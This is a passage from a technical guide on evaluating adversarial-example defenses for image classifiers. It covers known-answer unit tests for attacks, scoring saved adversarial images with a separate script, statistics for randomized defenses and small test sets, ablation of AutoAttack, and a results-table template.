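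Some checks need only a few extra runs. Doubling the number of attack steps should barely change the success rate, and allowing larger changes to the image should never lower it. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points out that the figures in SABRE's paper already contained all the evidence that its evaluation was faulty.

The explanation of why the components help each other is most useful when it leads to a prediction that the ablation can test. In feature squeezing, for example, the median filter is meant to remove large changes to a few pixels. If the attacker may change every pixel but only slightly, this explanation gives no reason to expect the filter to help.

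Passing the checklist doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. Its contributors warn that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defenses of the time did not satisfy them all.

### A test with a known answer

An attack can pass all these checks and still be too weak for the defense under test. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, therefore devised a unit test, which alters the defended model so that an adversarial example is certain to exist. An attack that can't find one there is too weak to support a claim of robustness. For each test image $x$, the evaluator does the following:

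1. Remove the classifier's last layer and keep everything before it. What remains turns an image into a list of features.
2. Make two sets of randomly altered copies of $x$. Copies in class 0 differ from $x$ by less than $\xi\varepsilon$, where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1. Copies in class 1 differ from it by exactly $\varepsilon$, the attacker's limit. The original image also belongs to class 0.
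3. Train a new last layer to tell the two classes apart from their features. If it can't do so perfectly, skip this image. Otherwise, rescale its weights so that its scores cover the same range as the original classifier's.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the new two-class model, starting from $x$. Every copy in class 1 is within the limit and has a different label from $x$, so it is an adversarial example.
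5. For comparison, try about as many random changes as the attack made queries.

With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\xi = 0.5$, for example, class 0 contains copies that differ from $x$ by less than 4/255, and class 1 contains copies that differ by 8/255. The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

The success rate of the random changes in the last step shows how hard the test is. If they succeed almost as often as the attack, passing the test is weak evidence that the attack works. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. Adding copies to class 0 or moving the boundary closer to the copies in class 1 makes the test harder. If the attack doesn't get a nearly perfect score on any version, it has failed the test.

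The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one of those two, the original attack scored 0.04 on the test. The evaluation code had let the network's batch-normalization statistics, which the network uses to rescale its internal values, change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

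The other was a detector, so it needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the copies in class 1 must get past the detector. But a detector designed for another task may reject almost nothing here, so an attack that ignores it could pass. The inverted version therefore requires the attacker to find images that the detector rejects. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

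The test checks only the attack, so it can miss mistakes in how the evaluator used it. EMPIR's original evaluation got a perfect score although its code gave the attack the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one. As a result, the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this problem because its two-class model classifies every unaltered image correctly. Conversely, four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had greatly reduced the accuracy of the defenses they targeted. A failed test means that a better attack probably exists, but the adversarial examples already found are still valid.

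*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* applies the test to the original evaluation of Ensemble everything everywhere. The evaluation passed only 60% of the time. In the other 40%, the attack missed an adversarial example that was certain to exist, so the real defense's high accuracy under that attack was weak evidence of robustness.

The evaluator should run the test on every variant, using that variant's own attack. The evaluator should keep any component after the last layer, such as CrossMax, in place during the test because it may obstruct the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues did something similar for the defense based on error-correcting codes by training an ensemble of new last layers. If the attack scores 0.6 on the full defense and 1.0 on a variant, the evaluator shouldn't credit the missing component with the difference in robust accuracy, because the attack was weaker when that component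 was present.

### Scoring saved images on the full defense

The final robustness figure has to come from attacking the full, unmodified defense within the designers' own limit on changes to the input, because a simplified pipeline is a different classifier that the designers never claimed was robust. The 2019 checklist applies the same rule to the limit. If designers claim that a defense resists changes up to a certain size under one distance measure, examples that are small only under another measure may be useful research, but they don't refute the claim.

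The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* broke this rule by accident. Its attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, PGD correctly kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point, but every new round started from the altered image instead of the original. Fort reran the code and measured the largest change after each round:

| Round | Largest change to a colour value |
|---|---|
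| 1 | 8/255 |
| 2 | about 15.8/255 |
| 3 | about 23.6/255 |
| 4 | about 30.5/255 |

After 20 rounds the change could reach 160/255. Fort shows one image with a change of 83/255, more than ten times the limit and plainly visible. He found the error while trying to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the changes. His results didn't match the attackers', so he examined their code. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, within days of his finding it.

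The first version reported robust accuracy of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100, and the corrected figures are 11.3% and 14%. This correction affects the claim that almost no robustness was left. The evidence that CrossMax masks gradients is unchanged, because the CIFAR-10 results for plain PGD, transfer from the averaging pipeline and EOT were the same in both versions.

The corrected version recommends saving the adversarial examples and scoring them with a separate script. This script should share no code with the attack. It loads the original and attacked images, confirms that

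$$\max_i \lVert x_i' - x_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

and that every colour value is valid, and then runs the attacked images through an untouched copy of the full defense. Here $x_i'$ is the attacked version of image $x_i$. Such a script would have rejected the faulty images in the second round.

A separate script also prevents other bugs in the attack code from creating a false success, though they can still make the attack miss adversarial examples. The benchmark that Carlini and colleagues built for AI agents relies on this and accepts images from any attack, however strange, because measuring the defense's accuracy on them is enough to judge the result.

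### Repeating the test for random defenses

With a random defense, the script gives a different accuracy each time it runs. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured this variation on diffusion purifiers. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy under attack was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% when they purified each image once. When they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications, it ranged only from 55.00% to 58.33%.

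Averaging can also change the result systematically. These are their figures for DiffPure on 510 CIFAR-10 images at $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

| Attack | Accuracy with one purification | Accuracy with outputs averaged over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.00% | 93.33% |
| APGD with full gradients | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| DiffAttack | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| BPDA | 80.39% | 86.08% |

With more purifications, the strongest attack looks stronger and the two weaker ones look weaker. The gap between the full-gradient attack and DiffAttack almost doubles, from 9.8 to 18.8 points. This happens because averaging makes the usual result for each image more likely. If the defense classifies an image correctly on 60% of runs, a majority vote over 50 runs is correct about 90% of the time, but if it is correct on only 40% of runs, the vote is usually wrong.

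The right-hand column therefore describes a different defense from DiffPure, which purifies each image once. Du and colleagues want to measure the classifier that averages over all possible purifications. To get a stable figure for DiffPure as published, an evaluator should run the single-purification test many times and average the accuracies, without combining the outputs for each image.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that testing each image once understates the danger from an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, call such a test statistically invalid because one purification can't show how often a particular image will fool the defense. That is true of each image, but the average over many images is still an unbiased estimate of accuracy on the first try. The table shows three possible figures for one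 defense, calculated from three invented images.

| Image | Chance of a correct answer on one run | Majority vote over very many runs | Chance of ten correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Correct | 35% |
| B | 60% | Correct | 0.6% |
| C | 20% | Wrong | almost 0% |
| Accuracy | 57% | 67% | 12% |

All three are legitimate measures of robustness, so the report has to specify which one it uses. Using one measure for the full defense and another for a variant could produce a 55-point gap even if the two systems were identical.

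Du and colleagues also warn against counting an attack as successful the first time the defense makes a mistake, which was the bug in AutoAttack's version for random defenses. Suppose an image still gets the right label on 95% of runs, and the attack checks it once at each of 100 steps. The chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, so the attack would almost certainly count as a success. DiffAttack's designers reported 46.88% for DiffPure, well below both figures that Du and colleagues got when they scored that attack's saved images separately.

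The same error can occur when the evaluator picks the best of several saved examples for each image. The evaluator should choose the example using one set of random draws and score it using new ones. Rescoring takes much less time than attacking. For a purifier based on an energy-based model, Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per image to score saved examples and 13 minutes to repeat the full evaluation.

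### What 100 images can show

Attacks on slow defenses often use only 100 test images. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the evaluator tests $n$ images chosen at random, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

for $p = 0.5$ and $n = 100$. A measured accuracy of 50% is therefore compatible with anything from about 40% to 60%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A comparison of two variants on separate sets of images is less certain still, because both figures vary by chance.

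| Test images | Standard error at 50% accuracy | 95% margin for one variant | Difference needed between two variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 point | 1.4 points |

The evaluator can do better by testing both variants on the same images and counting those where the results differ. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first variant classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

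$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that removing a component lowers accuracy by 10 points on 100 images. If the variant misclassifies 12 images that the full defense got right, and correctly classifies 2 that it got wrong, the standard error is 3.6 points and the drop is probably real. If those counts are 30 and 20, the standard error is 7 points, and the same drop could easily be due to chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper gives only the two accuracies.

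At least six images must change, all in the same direction, for the result to be clear by this standard. If each change were equally likely to go either way, six would all agree 3% of the time, and five would all agree 6% of the time. A test on 100 images therefore can't support a difference of less than six points between two deterministic variants. In the designers' ablation, replacing CrossMax with its first subtraction and a mean lowered accuracy from 57.81% to 48.44%. If they used 64 images, as the figures suggest, the difference is six images, which is convincing only if no image changed the other way.

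Repeated runs on the same images don't reduce this uncertainty. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* reports 54.0% ± 2.0 accuracy under PGD, but the 2.0 is the variation over ten runs on one set of 100 images. A different 100 images could easily shift the result by 5 points. None of these margins covers chance differences from retraining or the possibility that the attack was too weak.

### Which parts of the attack are needed

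Ablating the attack can show an evaluator where to save time when there are dozens of variants to attack. Melis, Scionis and colleagues ablated AutoAttack in *Less Is More?*. They ran its four methods in the standard order on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding one method at a time, against three adversarially trained models and a k-winners-take-all network. The table shows the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, with random starting points and without EOT.

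| Methods run | WideResNet | ResNet-18 | Transformer | k-winners-take-all | Queries per image (WideResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 28.6 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 65.6 | 196 |
| Plus APGD aimed at each likely wrong class | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 1,440 |
| Plus the search for the smallest change | 32.2 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 76.7 | 3,290 |
| Plus Square | 32.2 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 86.3 | 6,683 |

On the adversarially trained models, the first two methods nearly matched the complete set with about a fifth of the queries. On the k-winners-take-all network, which masks its gradients, Square added almost 10 points. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend the first two methods for standard robust models and the complete set when an evaluator suspects gradient masking.

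Masking is nearly always possible in an ablation of a defense with several components. The shorter attack best suits variants with no component that could obstruct it, such as an adversarially trained base classifier. For the other variants, even the complete set isn't enough. It failed on 13.7% of images for the k-winners-take-all network, although the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced versions of that defense to 0.16% accuracy or less.

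The study also has the problem of overlapping components. AutoAttack passes on only the images that its earlier methods failed to fool, so a success that two methods share counts only for the earlier one. Melis and colleagues never changed the order or ran the later methods alone. Their results show that the last two methods add little after the first two, but not whether the second would be enough without the first. They also found that EOT made almost no difference, as we would expect on models without randomness.

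### A results table to fill in

The table below is for an imaginary defense that cleans the image, adds noise and uses an extra loss term in training. For each variant $S$, the two accuracy columns show $A(S,S)$ and $A(D,S)$. The bottom row gives the figure to report for the defense, based on the most effective saved example for each image.

The text beside the table should state the limit on changes to each image, the number of test images, and each variant's clean accuracy and unit-test score. For each randomized variant, it should also state how many times the evaluator ran it and whether the accuracy is for a single run, a vote or repeated tries. For comparisons with the full defense, the uncertainty column should include the numbers of images lost and gained.

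| Variant | Retrained? | Attack used | Accuracy on the variant | Accuracy after transfer to the full defense | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full defense | No | PGD with BPDA and EOT; steps and draws: … | …% | Same figure | ±… from images, ±… between runs |
| Without cleaning | No | PGD with EOT; steps and draws: … | …% | …% | ±…; images lost …, gained … |
| Without noise | No | PGD with BPDA; steps: … | …% | …% | ±…; images lost …, gained … |
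| Without cleaning or noise (base classifier) | No | AutoAttack | …% | …% | ±…; images lost …, gained … |
| Without the loss term | Yes, … copies | Same as for the full defense | …% | …% | ±… from images, ±… between copies |
| Without all three | Yes, … copies | AutoAttack | …% | …% | ±… from images, ±… between copies |
| Full defense, best saved example for each image | No | All of the above, scored with new random draws | Not applicable | …% | ±… from images, ±… between runs |
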